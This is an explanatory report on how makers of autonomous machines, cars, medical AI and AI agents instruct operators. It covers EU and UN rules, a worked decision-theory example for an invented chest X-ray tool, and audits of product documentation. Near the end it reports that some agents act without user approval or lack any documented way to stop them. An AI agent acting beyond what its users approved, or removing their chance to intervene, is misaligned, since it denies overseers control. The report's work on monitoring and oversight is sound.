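The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Suppose a farm buys a driverless tractor that sprays an orchard while a worker supervises it from an office. The regulation requires the manufacturer to supply instructions that describe the intended use and warn against wrong uses that experience has shown to occur. Manufacturers have a century of experience with how farmers misuse ordinary tractors, but little with new kinds of autonomous machine.

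The instructions must also cover the risks that remain despite the machine's design and guards, the protective measures users should take, any training operators need, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. Some of these duties are very exact, such as stating the noise level at the operator's position if it exceeds 70 decibels. But no comparable rule requires the manufacturer to state how often the tractor's cameras fail to recognise a person between the trees, which matters far more to anyone walking through the orchard.

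The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. The instructions for such machinery must specify the characteristics of its danger zones and of the areas where it is meant to travel and work. For the tractor, these could include the steepest slope it can handle and the distance people must keep from the sprayer.

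The machine itself must provide most of what the supervisor needs. The system must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the tractor is doing and where it is, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require them to intervene. They can then stop the tractor, restart it, or move it to a safe position. If the supervisory function is off, the tractor must not be able to operate. Under these rules, the product signals when to intervene, and a busy worker is much more likely to notice that signal than an instruction in a manual.

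A machine can't send an alert about a danger it doesn't detect, so a tractor that misclassifies a crouching picker as a bush will give no warning. The Regulation doesn't specifically require instructions to describe such failures, though the general duty to disclose remaining risks should cover the ones the manufacturer knows about. Under a separate design requirement, machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. A screen that shows the tractor's next turn would let a supervisor notice that it is about to drive towards someone it has not detected.

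Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, so usually nobody outside the company reads the instructions before sale. But a notified body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. The tractor would need this assessment if such a system decided when to brake for people, but might not if the system only decided how much to spray.

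In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed that the AI Act would no longer apply directly to machinery and that the Commission could add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Under that agreement, the tractor's manufacturer would base its instructions on the existing machinery rules and any AI requirements the Commission adds, rather than on the list in Article 13 of the AI Act.

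### Cars

The car industry has a common vocabulary for autonomy in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving features into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 the driver must watch the road, even when a Level 2 feature steers, brakes and accelerates. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person can look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to safety by itself if nobody responds, and Level 5 removes the limits on where and when it can drive.

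A level applies to a feature while it is in use, so the same car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and Level 2 on the next road. The car steers itself at both levels, but the driver may read messages at Level 3 and must watch the traffic at Level 2. J3016 only defines terms and doesn't oblige anyone to explain them to drivers. "Level 2" on a brochure would mean little to most buyers, who would understand "you must watch the road at all times" without explanation.

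UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads, concentrates on what the car must tell the driver during the journey. The car must show whether the system is active and whether it has failed. When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a take-over request ("transition demand" in the Regulation) and intensify it within four seconds. The car must also stop showing films or other entertainment on its own screens when it issues the request. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. Experiments are needed to find out whether ten seconds is long enough.

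UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, where the driver has to notice errors without waiting to be asked to intervene. The car must therefore monitor whether the driver is paying attention and issue escalating warnings if not. The manufacturer must provide clear and accessible information about what the system can do, its limits and what remains the driver's job. It must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its capabilities.

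Some national and state laws go further on names and advertising. Since 2023, California has barred manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. They must also give buyers a separate notice of the feature's name, functions and limitations, both when they deliver a new car and when a software update adds such a feature. The update notice is especially sensible because owners who receive a feature this way have no salesperson to ask about it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without monitoring, but the government planned to implement the Act fully only in the second half of 2027.

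The UN has also been working on a regulation for automated driving systems that goes beyond lane keeping. A working party endorsed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. This approach suits systems that differ widely, but it gives manufacturers fewer fixed numbers than Regulation 157 and leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

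In countries that apply the UN regulations, an approval authority assesses these systems, including the warnings they give, before they are sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the manual or the warnings in advance.

### Where the rules are precise and where they are vague

| Information | Medical devices | Machinery | Cars |
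|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Precise: use, patients, users and contraindications | Precise: intended use and known misuse, plus working areas for autonomous mobile machines | Fairly precise: each UN regulation covers a defined type of system, and its limits must be clear to the driver |
| Outputs | General in EU law; detailed in the FDA's draft advice | Exact for noise; little on errors of recognition | Precise for system status, failures and warnings |
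| Autonomy | No separate item in EU law; a heading in the FDA's draft | A definition of autonomous mobile machinery, but no graded scale | The clearest vocabulary, in the SAE levels |
| Intervention | Measures for malfunctions; little on errors in normal operation | Alerts to a supervisor and limited remote commands | Timed take-over requests at Level 3; constant attention at Level 2 |

Purpose is the only information that all three sectors regulate with some precision. It is also the easiest to regulate, because a manufacturer can decide what a product is for but has to discover how it fails. Rules on when to intervene vary the most. Regulation 157 specifies the timing to the second, while under medical-device law a radiologist gets only general warnings. This is partly because a car can often detect that it is reaching its limits, whereas X-ray software usually cannot detect that it has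 missed something.

The biggest gap in all three sectors is guidance on what people should do about errors the system doesn't signal. The rules for Level 2 cars address these errors by requiring constant attention, which people find very hard to sustain. The medical and machinery rules mostly require manufacturers to disclose the risk and leave them to work out which visible circumstances, such as a patient lying down or a picker crouching among the trees, should prompt a person to check.

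## Deriving instructions for one system: a worked example

A provider can derive much of what operators need to know from a system's error rates. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

This example uses an invented tool that examines chest X-rays and flags any that show an abnormality needing treatment or another test, such as a collapsed lung or a tumour. Two sites buy it, and each takes 200 scans a day. One is a clinic that screens healthy workers, where 1% of scans show such an abnormality, and the other is an emergency hospital, where 10% do.

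In the provider's tests, the tool flagged 90% of abnormal scans (its sensitivity) and left 95% of normal scans unflagged (its specificity).

The calculations assume that these rates are exactly right and hold at both sites, that the patients and X-ray machines don't change, and that people who read the instructions act on them. None of these assumptions is fully true in practice. For example, if the provider tested the tool on only 100 abnormal scans, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. Only experiments can show whether people act on the instructions.

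### What a flag means at each site

| In 10,000 scans | Clinic (1% abnormal) | Hospital (10% abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal and flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Abnormal but not flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Normal but flagged | 495 | 450 |
| Normal and not flagged | 9,405 | 8,550 |
| Flags that are right | 90 of 585 (15%) | 900 of 1,350 (67%) |
| Unflagged scans that hide an abnormality | 10 of 9,415 (about 1 in 940) | 100 of 8,650 (about 1 in 87) |

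The positive predictive value, or share of flags that are correct, equals sensitivity × prevalence divided by the share of all scans that the tool flags. At the clinic, that is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 15%.

The tool would be exactly as accurate at the clinic as at the hospital, but most of its flags would be wrong, so a radiologist who moved from the hospital to the clinic might think it had broken. The flags would still be useful, because a flagged scan at the clinic is about 145 times as likely to be abnormal as an unflagged one. If she knows from the instructions to expect about 85 wrong flags in every 100, she is less likely to start ignoring the flags.

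The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that are normal, can mislead in the opposite direction. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which this value was 99.7% for collapsed lungs. Only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the software found three of them. Software that never flagged anything would have scored 98.8%. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues point out that the figure does not apply in places where collapsed lungs are more common, such as a major trauma unit.

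So the provider should give sensitivity and specificity, and each site should use them to calculate the two predictive values for its own patients. A site can use last year's reports to estimate how common abnormalities are. The radiologist's copy needs only the predictive values, preferably as counts.

### When an unflagged scan is worth checking

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the check has a cost and still misses some errors. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

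*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that a radiologist takes two minutes to read and report a scan, that she finds 80% of the abnormalities the tool missed, and that missing an abnormality is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of her time. Checking is then worth her time when *p* is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.25%. At the hospital, 1.16% of unflagged scans contain an abnormality, so two minutes of reading prevents an expected loss of about nine minutes. At the clinic, only 0.11% do, so the same reading prevents an expected loss of less than one minute. Under these assumptions, radiologists should read the unflagged scans at the hospital but not at the clinic. They should read flagged scans at both, since many healthy people would otherwise have needless tests.

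Doctors have used a version of this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic model by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating are equally good. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how they added a lower threshold, where ruling the disease out and ordering a test are equally good. The radiologist's check corresponds to the test.

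Their version also counts the harm done when a test wrongly finds disease. If the radiologist wrongly sees an abnormality in 1% of normal scans, and each such mistake leads to an hour of further tests, the average time a check takes, including those tests, rises from 2 minutes to about 2.6. The threshold becomes 0.33%, which doesn't change the answer at either site.

The values of *L* and *c* matter far more. If the clinic left its unflagged scans unread, it would save about six hours of reading a day and miss about one more patient every six working days, or about 39 hours of radiologist time saved for each additional patient missed. Many people would find that unacceptable when the missed abnormality may be an early cancer. If missing an abnormality is worse than losing 39 hours, the clinic should read the unflagged scans too. Reading can also take much less than two minutes. In one large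 study that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues review, radiologists without AI took about 15 seconds per chest X-ray. If a check took only that much time, the threshold would fall to 0.03%, and the clinic would again have to read every scan. A provider should therefore publish the error rates and the rule, and let the people responsible for the patients choose the value of *L*.

The clinic can also use the rule to identify groups of scans that need more attention. In one study of patients lying on their backs, software detected only 61% of collapsed lungs. If the invented tool had a sensitivity of 60% for such patients, it would miss 40 abnormal scans in 10,000 at the clinic instead of 10. About 0.42% of the unflagged scans would then contain an abnormality, which is above the threshold. The clinic could therefore instruct radiologists to read every scan of a patient who was lying down.

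#### How sure must the provider be?

A site should not stop checking because of the provider's test results alone. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), shows that finding no errors in about 3/t audited cases gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below a threshold t. For a threshold of 0.25%, that is about 1,200 unflagged scans, or six to seven days' worth at the clinic.

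An audit of this size would usually fail even if the tool were good enough. If the true miss rate were 0.11%, there would be only a 28% chance of finding no misses in 1,200 scans. The clinic would do better to audit 7,000 scans and accept up to ten misses, which would give the same confidence and let the tool pass about 87% of the time. But this would take more than seven weeks of scans and 233 hours of reading, and the calculation assumes that the auditors miss nothing.

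If the provider is unsure of the error rate, it should give the higher estimate. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses almost five times as much as one who believes it is ten times its true value. In an experiment, Lijo also had an AI model check figures in short business documents. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the true rate, and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of documents. With the true rate, it let none through. The experiment does not show how people would behave.

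#### Whose loss counts?

A radiologist and her employer may not lose the same amount when she misses something. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how carefully to check an AI's output and an employer who cares mainly about the result. In the model, a worker who understands the AI perfectly can still rationally check too little, and a small difference in the ability to find errors can be the difference between checking carefully and not checking.

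This could easily happen at the hospital. If a radiologist under pressure to clear her list counts a miss as 200 minutes instead of 1,000, her own threshold for reading a scan is 1.25%. Only 1.16% of unflagged scans contain an abnormality, so she would stop reading them. Better information about the tool would not help, because she has already used that information correctly. The hospital has to instruct her to read these scans and give her time to do so.

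### A trigger from the expected number of flags

The checking rule covers single scans. An operator also needs to notice when the tool's overall behavior changes, and the simplest sign to watch is how many scans it flags.

At the clinic the tool should flag 5.85% of scans, or about 12 of the 200 it sees each day. The daily number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.0585 × 0.9415), or about 3.3. Quality control teams commonly investigate results more than three standard deviations from the expected value, which here means 22 or more flags in a day, or 1 or fewer. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to monitor clinical AI with such limits, which come from manufacturing.

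Even if nothing is wrong, the clinic will see 22 or more flags on about one day in 290, which is rare enough for staff to take the trigger seriously. If a new X-ray machine cut the specificity from 95% to 90%, the tool would flag about 22 scans a day, and the trigger would go off on about half of all days.

The hospital should expect 27 flags a day and investigate any day with 42 or more, or 12 or fewer. If it used the clinic's upper limit, it would have a false alarm on most days.

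A crossed limit does not prove that the tool is faulty, since the clinic may have spent the day screening retired miners. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI "judges" that grade the output of other clinical AI, recommends a review that is proportionate to the risk and also covers the mix of patients. It also sensibly warns that switching off a system may remove a safeguard, so people should first make sure that the fallback works.

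#### What the count misses

At the clinic, the daily count would almost never reveal the failure that matters most, in which the tool stops recognising abnormalities but keeps making its usual false alarms. The expected number of flags would fall only from 11.7 to 9.9 a day, because most of them were already wrong. The count would cross the lower limit of one flag on about one day in 2,250. At the hospital, where most flags are right, the same failure would cut the count from 27 to 9 and set off the trigger on most days.

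Some faults don't change the number of flags. If the software attached each result to the next patient on the list, the clinic would still see its usual 12 flags, but on the wrong people.

More sensitive statistics help somewhat. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the expected rate, so that a lasting change shows even if no single day looks unusual. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated such monitoring for two commercial chest X-ray products at British hospitals. For each kind of finding, they used charts to compare the software's outputs with those expected for the patient's age and sex, looking for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. On 898 X-rays from one site, most findings were stable and four set off a signal. They caution that some of these signals may be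 chance, because they ran many charts at once. At the clinic, a complete failure to recognise abnormalities would lower the odds of a flag by only 16%, so a chart designed to detect a halving would probably miss it.

Somebody therefore has to compare the tool's outputs with the truth. If radiologists read every scan, they can count the abnormalities they find on unflagged ones. The clinic should expect about three over 20 working days. Nine or more would be over three standard deviations above that, and a tool that had stopped recognising abnormalities would miss nine in about six days.

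If nobody reads the unflagged scans, the clinic needs random audits. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the scans the AI called normal. Suppose they read 5% of those scans and find 80% of the misses among them. Each missed patient then has a 4% chance of being found, so the tool would miss about 25 people on average before the audit found the first. The clinic could discover a complete failure much sooner by running a few test scans with known abnormalities through the tool each morning, although this wouldn't reveal a problem caused by new kinds of patient.

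Few manufacturers seem to plan for any of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

The calculations also treat errors as independent. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that the errors of AI agents tend to cluster. In records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks, they could predict later errors better when they accounted for earlier ones. They call this analysis exploratory, and their suggested explanation, that an agent builds on its own mistakes, does not apply to a tool that examines each X-ray separately. But X-rays can share a cause of error, such as a badly adjusted machine, so one missed abnormality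 is a good reason to look again at other scans from the same machine that day.

### What the tool does without asking

Suppose the tool has two modes. In sorting mode, it only reorders the worklist. In reporting mode, it also reports unflagged scans as normal by itself. A description of its autonomy should cover four things.

| | Sorting mode | Reporting mode |
|---|---|---|
| What happens without approval | Flagged scans move to the top of the worklist | Flagged scans move to the top, and the tool writes a "no abnormality" report for every other scan |
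| What waits for a person | The reading and reporting of every scan | The reading and reporting of flagged scans |
| What people can reverse, and for how long | The radiologist can restore the order of arrival at any time, but cannot undo a delay that has already happened | The radiologist can cancel a report within 30 minutes, and after that can only send a correction |
| What happens if nobody responds | Every scan stays in the worklist | The report goes to the patient's doctor after 30 minutes |

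The last row matters most to a radiologist who is called away to an emergency. In sorting mode, a patient whose abnormality the tool missed may wait about 24 minutes behind a dozen flagged scans, at two minutes each. In reporting mode, the same patient may go home with a normal report. A correction may arrive too late, or the doctor may not notice it. The 30 minutes also don't help at night if nobody is on duty, so the provider should make the tool hold its reports until somebody is.

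Both modes have real counterparts. The US federal rule for triage software, published on eCFR, covers products that do not remove cases from the reading queue and that leave the usual standard of care as the default for every case. Only sorting mode fits this description. In the EU, Oxipit has certification for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara has EU clearance to do the same for clearly normal mammograms. According to Nash and colleagues, such reporting is currently illegal in the UK, where a human must sign off every report.

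Vara's announcement describes a monitoring system that automatically returns a site to full reading by radiologists whenever certain signals go outside set limits. This is better than a written trigger because it works even if nobody is watching. The invented tool should also leave reporting mode automatically when the number of flags crosses a limit.

To offer reporting mode at the hospital, a provider would have to adjust the tool so that it missed fewer abnormalities. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software adjusted in this way had a sensitivity above 99%, but a specificity of only 28% to 67%. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, the tool would leave 4,510 of the hospital's 10,000 scans unflagged, and 10 of them would contain an abnormality. That share, 0.22%, is just under the threshold. With a specificity of 28%, it would be 0.40%, because the same 10 misses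 would be among far fewer normal scans. The adjustment would also cause more false alarms. With a specificity of 50%, only 18% of flags would be right, down from 67%.

These figures are close to what researchers have measured. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of such software, found that it had an average sensitivity of 97.8% and handled an average of 42.3% of scans by itself. The review puts radiologists' sensitivity between 53.6% and 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease, so a human check also misses some cases.

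The word "normal" also needs a definition. Nash and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition for chest X-rays, and that studies have differed in how they treat long-standing or minor changes. They want manufacturers to disclose their criteria. They also point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. If the tool isn't given the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, its report should therefore not advise against further tests.

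#### Why one level is not enough

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each can be automated to a different degree, so this scheme is more informative than the single number many people use to describe autonomy, such as the SAE level of a car. For decisions and actions, the paper uses a scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

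The first two functions are the same in both modes, with the tool receiving every scan automatically and analysing it without help. In sorting mode, it then decides only the reading order and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. In reporting mode, it also decides that a patient is healthy and tells the doctor.

Ranking sorting and reporting by level alone would put them in the wrong order. Sorting is at level 7 because the tool moves a scan and then shows the radiologist a flag. Reporting is at level 6 because she has 30 minutes to cancel, yet it can do far more harm. The level doesn't account for what the tool is deciding, how bad a mistake would be, or whether anyone is there to use the veto.

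The scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues avoids part of this problem by rating each function separately. It helps a provider decide what to automate, but it is less suitable as an instruction. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A radiologist also needs to know that the system will send a report in 30 minutes unless she cancels it, and the label "level 6 for decisions" is of no use to her.

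### The instruction sheet

The results fit on a short sheet for the clinic's radiologists. The sheet assumes that the clinic has set its own value for *L*, passed the audit and decided to allow reporting mode.

| Topic | What the radiologist reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The tool looks for abnormalities that need treatment or another test. Use it only for frontal chest X-rays of adults. |
| FLAGGED | Read this scan first. Of every 100 flags here, about 15 are right. |
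| NOT FLAGGED | The tool found nothing. About 1 in 940 of these scans hides an abnormality. |
| NOT PROCESSED | The tool did not analyse this scan. Read it as you would without the tool. |
| If the worklist shows SORTING | The tool changes only the order. Read every scan. |
| If the worklist shows REPORTING | The tool reports unflagged scans as normal after 30 minutes unless you cancel. Read every flagged scan, every scan of a patient who was lying down and every scan marked AUDIT. |
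| If you leave and nobody takes over | Switch to SORTING first. |
| If you find an abnormality on an unflagged scan | Cancel or correct the report and call the patient's doctor. Then look again at today's unflagged scans from the same machine. |
| If there are 22 or more flags in a day, or 1 or fewer | Switch to SORTING, read the day's unflagged scans and tell the imaging manager. |

The lines on the outputs go further than US law requires for triage software. The eCFR's list of required labelling for such products has no item on interpreting the output, although its list for software that both detects and diagnoses disease does. The hospital's sheet would give 67 correct flags in every 100, one hidden abnormality in every 87 unflagged scans, and limits of 42 and 12 flags. It would omit reporting mode unless the provider adjusted the tool.

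The manager and the IT administrator need the same description of the purpose, but several other lines change.

| Topic | Imaging manager | IT administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Recalculate the predictive values and flag limits every year, and whenever the clinic starts screening a new group. | Each evening, compare the number of scans sent with the number analysed. Report any difference to the manager. |
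| Autonomy | SORTING saves no readings. REPORTING saves about six hours a day and misses about one more patient every six working days. You decide whether the clinic uses it. | If the connection fails, confirm that reports have stopped and that every scan is back in the worklist. |
| When to step in | If the flags cross a limit, keep REPORTING off until you know why. Do the same if readers find nine or more missed abnormalities in 20 working days of SORTING. | Run the test scans each morning. If the tool misses one that it normally flags, switch to SORTING and call the provider. |
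| Changes | After an update, or when a new X-ray machine arrives, use SORTING until a new audit is complete. | Tell the manager before you install an update or connect a machine. |
| Records | Keep the audit results and the reason for each change of mode. | Export the logs before the system deletes them. |

The line about logs comes from a problem that Luis and colleagues had. The platform they tested kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. It had deleted the data from their second site by the time they went to collect it, so they could not tell whether the software's behaviour there had changed.

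## Audits of the instructions and documents that exist

Several groups of researchers have audited the documents of real AI products. Most of these audits concern medical software, especially in radiology. The researchers check each document for a list of items, such as the intended patients or the error rate. This lets them cover hundreds of products, but a vague entry often scores as well as a precise one, and the researchers rarely know whether an accuracy figure is true.

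### What the product is for

Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, examined how vendors describe the purpose of their AI products. They asked vendors of products certified in the EU for their intended-use statements and received statements for 157 of 203 products in 2022. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, they checked the remaining 139 for six items taken from international standards.

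| Item | Statements that include it | Example for a chest X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operating principle | 116 (83%) | Marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) | The chest |
| Medical indication | 89 (64%) | Collapsed lung |
| Users | 81 (58%) | Radiologists |
| Patients | 29 (21%) | Adults |
| Setting | 24 (17%) | Emergency departments |

Only seven statements had all six items, and 78 had three or fewer. One described its product as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A hospital can't tell from this whether the software is for hands or chests, or for children or adults.

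Patients and setting are the items most often missing, although the worked example showed how much a flag's value depends on them. Triage software, the type SmartChest belongs to, did well on most items. Of 18 such products, 17 had statements covering the disease, body part and users, but only two had statements covering the patients.

Statements for products certified under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 were not clearly better than those for products certified under the older directive. A larger share specified the patients (10 of 32, or 31%, compared with 19 of 107, or 18%), but a smaller share gave the medical indication (17 of 32, or 53%, compared with 72 of 107, or 67%).

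Van Leeuwen and colleagues also looked for ambiguity. They found disclaimers in 56 statements and judged that 13 of these contradicted the product's own claims. One chest X-ray tool, for example, lists suspected findings and shows where they are, but is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device" or to help decide how to manage the patient. This leaves it unclear what a radiologist may do with the list. But the true number of contradictions may be lower than 13. Seven involved advice to follow the usual standard of care, and a tool can sensibly flag an image and still leave the radiologist to read it as usual, as SmartChest does.

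The vendors of 46 products did not reply. If their intended-use statements were worse than the others, these figures understate the problem. However, the intended-use statement is only one part of the instructions, so an item missing from it may appear elsewhere in the manual.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology products in the EU's medium-to-high risk class IIb and found full information about the intended use for 11 of them. This is consistent with the larger study, because the questions about intended use covered the task, input, output and human oversight. These correspond mostly to the operating principle, the item that vendors supplied most often in the larger study. So in the early 2020s, makers usually explained what their software did but often left out which patients it was for and where to use it. Even the explanations had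 gaps, and the information about one product in the 2024 sample, SenseCare Chest, did not specify whether it accepts frontal X-rays, side views or both.

### How well it works and where it fails

Fehr and colleagues asked 55 questions about each of 14 products and used public documents to score each answer as one, half or zero points. Total scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The products did better on questions about purpose than on the rest. Seven products had no public information about their training data, and four had no published results from testing in clinical settings.

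Only seven products had published caveats about where or on whom to use them, and none of these sets was complete. CAD4TB, a tuberculosis tool, was limited to people over the age of four. Vara's documents contained a warning that older women may have been under-represented, but not that the software was untested outside Germany. Oxipit's software, which can report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, was the only product whose documents discussed harm from a wrong diagnosis, and they described that harm as negligible.

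The total score is a poor measure of what an operator would learn. The questions include whether patients consented to the use of their data and whether an ethics board reviewed the product, and only three cover caveats for use. The score also depends heavily on journal articles. Products with at least one article scored 22.7% or more, and products with none scored 11.8% or less. One author did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website. Fehr and colleagues defend this limit as realistic, which is fair for a busy doctor but less so for a hospital about to buy the software.

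Both European audits describe products as they were in 2022 or early 2023. Detailed information about EU-certified products is still not public, so *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a 2026 study, had to rely on vendors' reports and public material. The EU's device register, Eudamed, had not yet been filled.

Auditors have more to work with in the United States, where the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 24% gave a sensitivity and 6% gave a positive predictive value. Some of the devices are scanners or measuring instruments, for which these figures may make little sense, so not every summary should be expected to include them. But people can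 misuse or misread almost any device, and only 4.3% of the summaries listed user errors as a risk.

Lin and colleagues also found that one manufacturer had to recall a device because its labelling lacked precautionary statements.

The share of summaries that reported a check for demographic bias rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share that reported results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

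In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) scored summaries from as recently as 2025 for evidence on six principles: fairness, universality (whether the software works at different sites), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Evidence of usability could be a test with users or an account of how the software fits into clinical work. It appeared in 36.2% of the summaries they scored from 2021 but only 16.2% of those from 2025. Much of it was just a reference to standards such as IEC 62366, with little about how clinicians interact with the AI.

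These percentages overstate how often the summaries report evidence. Salih and colleagues started with 1,105 summaries, excluded 586 because they contained no relevant evidence, and calculated their results from the other 519. Including the excluded summaries lowers the share with any usability evidence from 26% to 12% and raises the share with no evidence on any of the six principles from 25% to 65%. However, a manufacturer may have tested its software with users and left the results out of the summary.

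Some information is missing because nobody has produced it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 review of published studies and registered trials, covers every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. If no study has measured whether patients benefit from a tool, a radiologist can't learn that from better-written instructions.

Documentation for predictive models in hospital record systems has similar gaps. Fifteen reporting guidelines for such models together list 220 different items to report. Documentation for 12 commonly used models from Epic, a large US vendor of record systems, contained less than half of the items that applied to them. Those documents predate the federal rule on source attributes, which has applied to vendors of record systems since January 2025, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.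 No audit seems to have tested whether the rule made vendors disclose more.

### What agents do without approval and how to stop them

AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or updating customer records. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, then invited the companies to correct the entries.

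Eight of the fields concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in only one. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

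The 2025 index rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. Most browser agents were at L4 or L5. But the researchers assigned these ratings themselves, and many products cover several levels. For example, ChatGPT users could ask a question or have the agent act on a website from the same chat window. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

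HubSpot's Breeze, which automates office work, shows why a single statement about approval is not enough. By default, a person had to approve an agent's actions. But an agent that started automatically, for example when a customer record changed, could act in the background without approval. The description "requires approval by default" would be accurate, but it could easily mislead a manager who had set up automatic triggers.

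Products that look similar to the user also handled approval differently. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, went ahead once it had a request, and the user could not easily step in until it had finished. Someone using either agent to order office supplies needs to know this beforehand, because with Comet they may not get a later chance to correct a wrong quantity.

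The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop each of 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that can act on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a company stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one agent starts sending out wrong invoices, the company may have to shut down others that are working properly, which a manager may hesitate to do.

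A stop button also helps little if the user can't see what the agent is doing. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

The researchers did not run experiments on the agents, which matters particularly for stop controls. The index could list a working but undocumented stop button as missing, or one that fails as present. The companies could have corrected such errors, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Many of these products have probably changed since, so an operator should check the current version before relying on any entry.

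Language model documentation fills few of these gaps. Large developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks, but Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model can't describe approval steps that another company has added. EU law also requires providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) evaluates these summaries, but even an excellent summary of training content would not include guidance on when to stop an agent.

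### Do customers receive more than the public?

Makers can fairly object that most of these audits cover the wrong documents. A hospital that buys X-ray software gets a manual, and perhaps training and a contact at the company, none of which appears in an FDA summary. Fehr and colleagues concede that customers may know more than the public does, and Salih and colleagues accept that missing information in a summary does not prove the device is inadequate.

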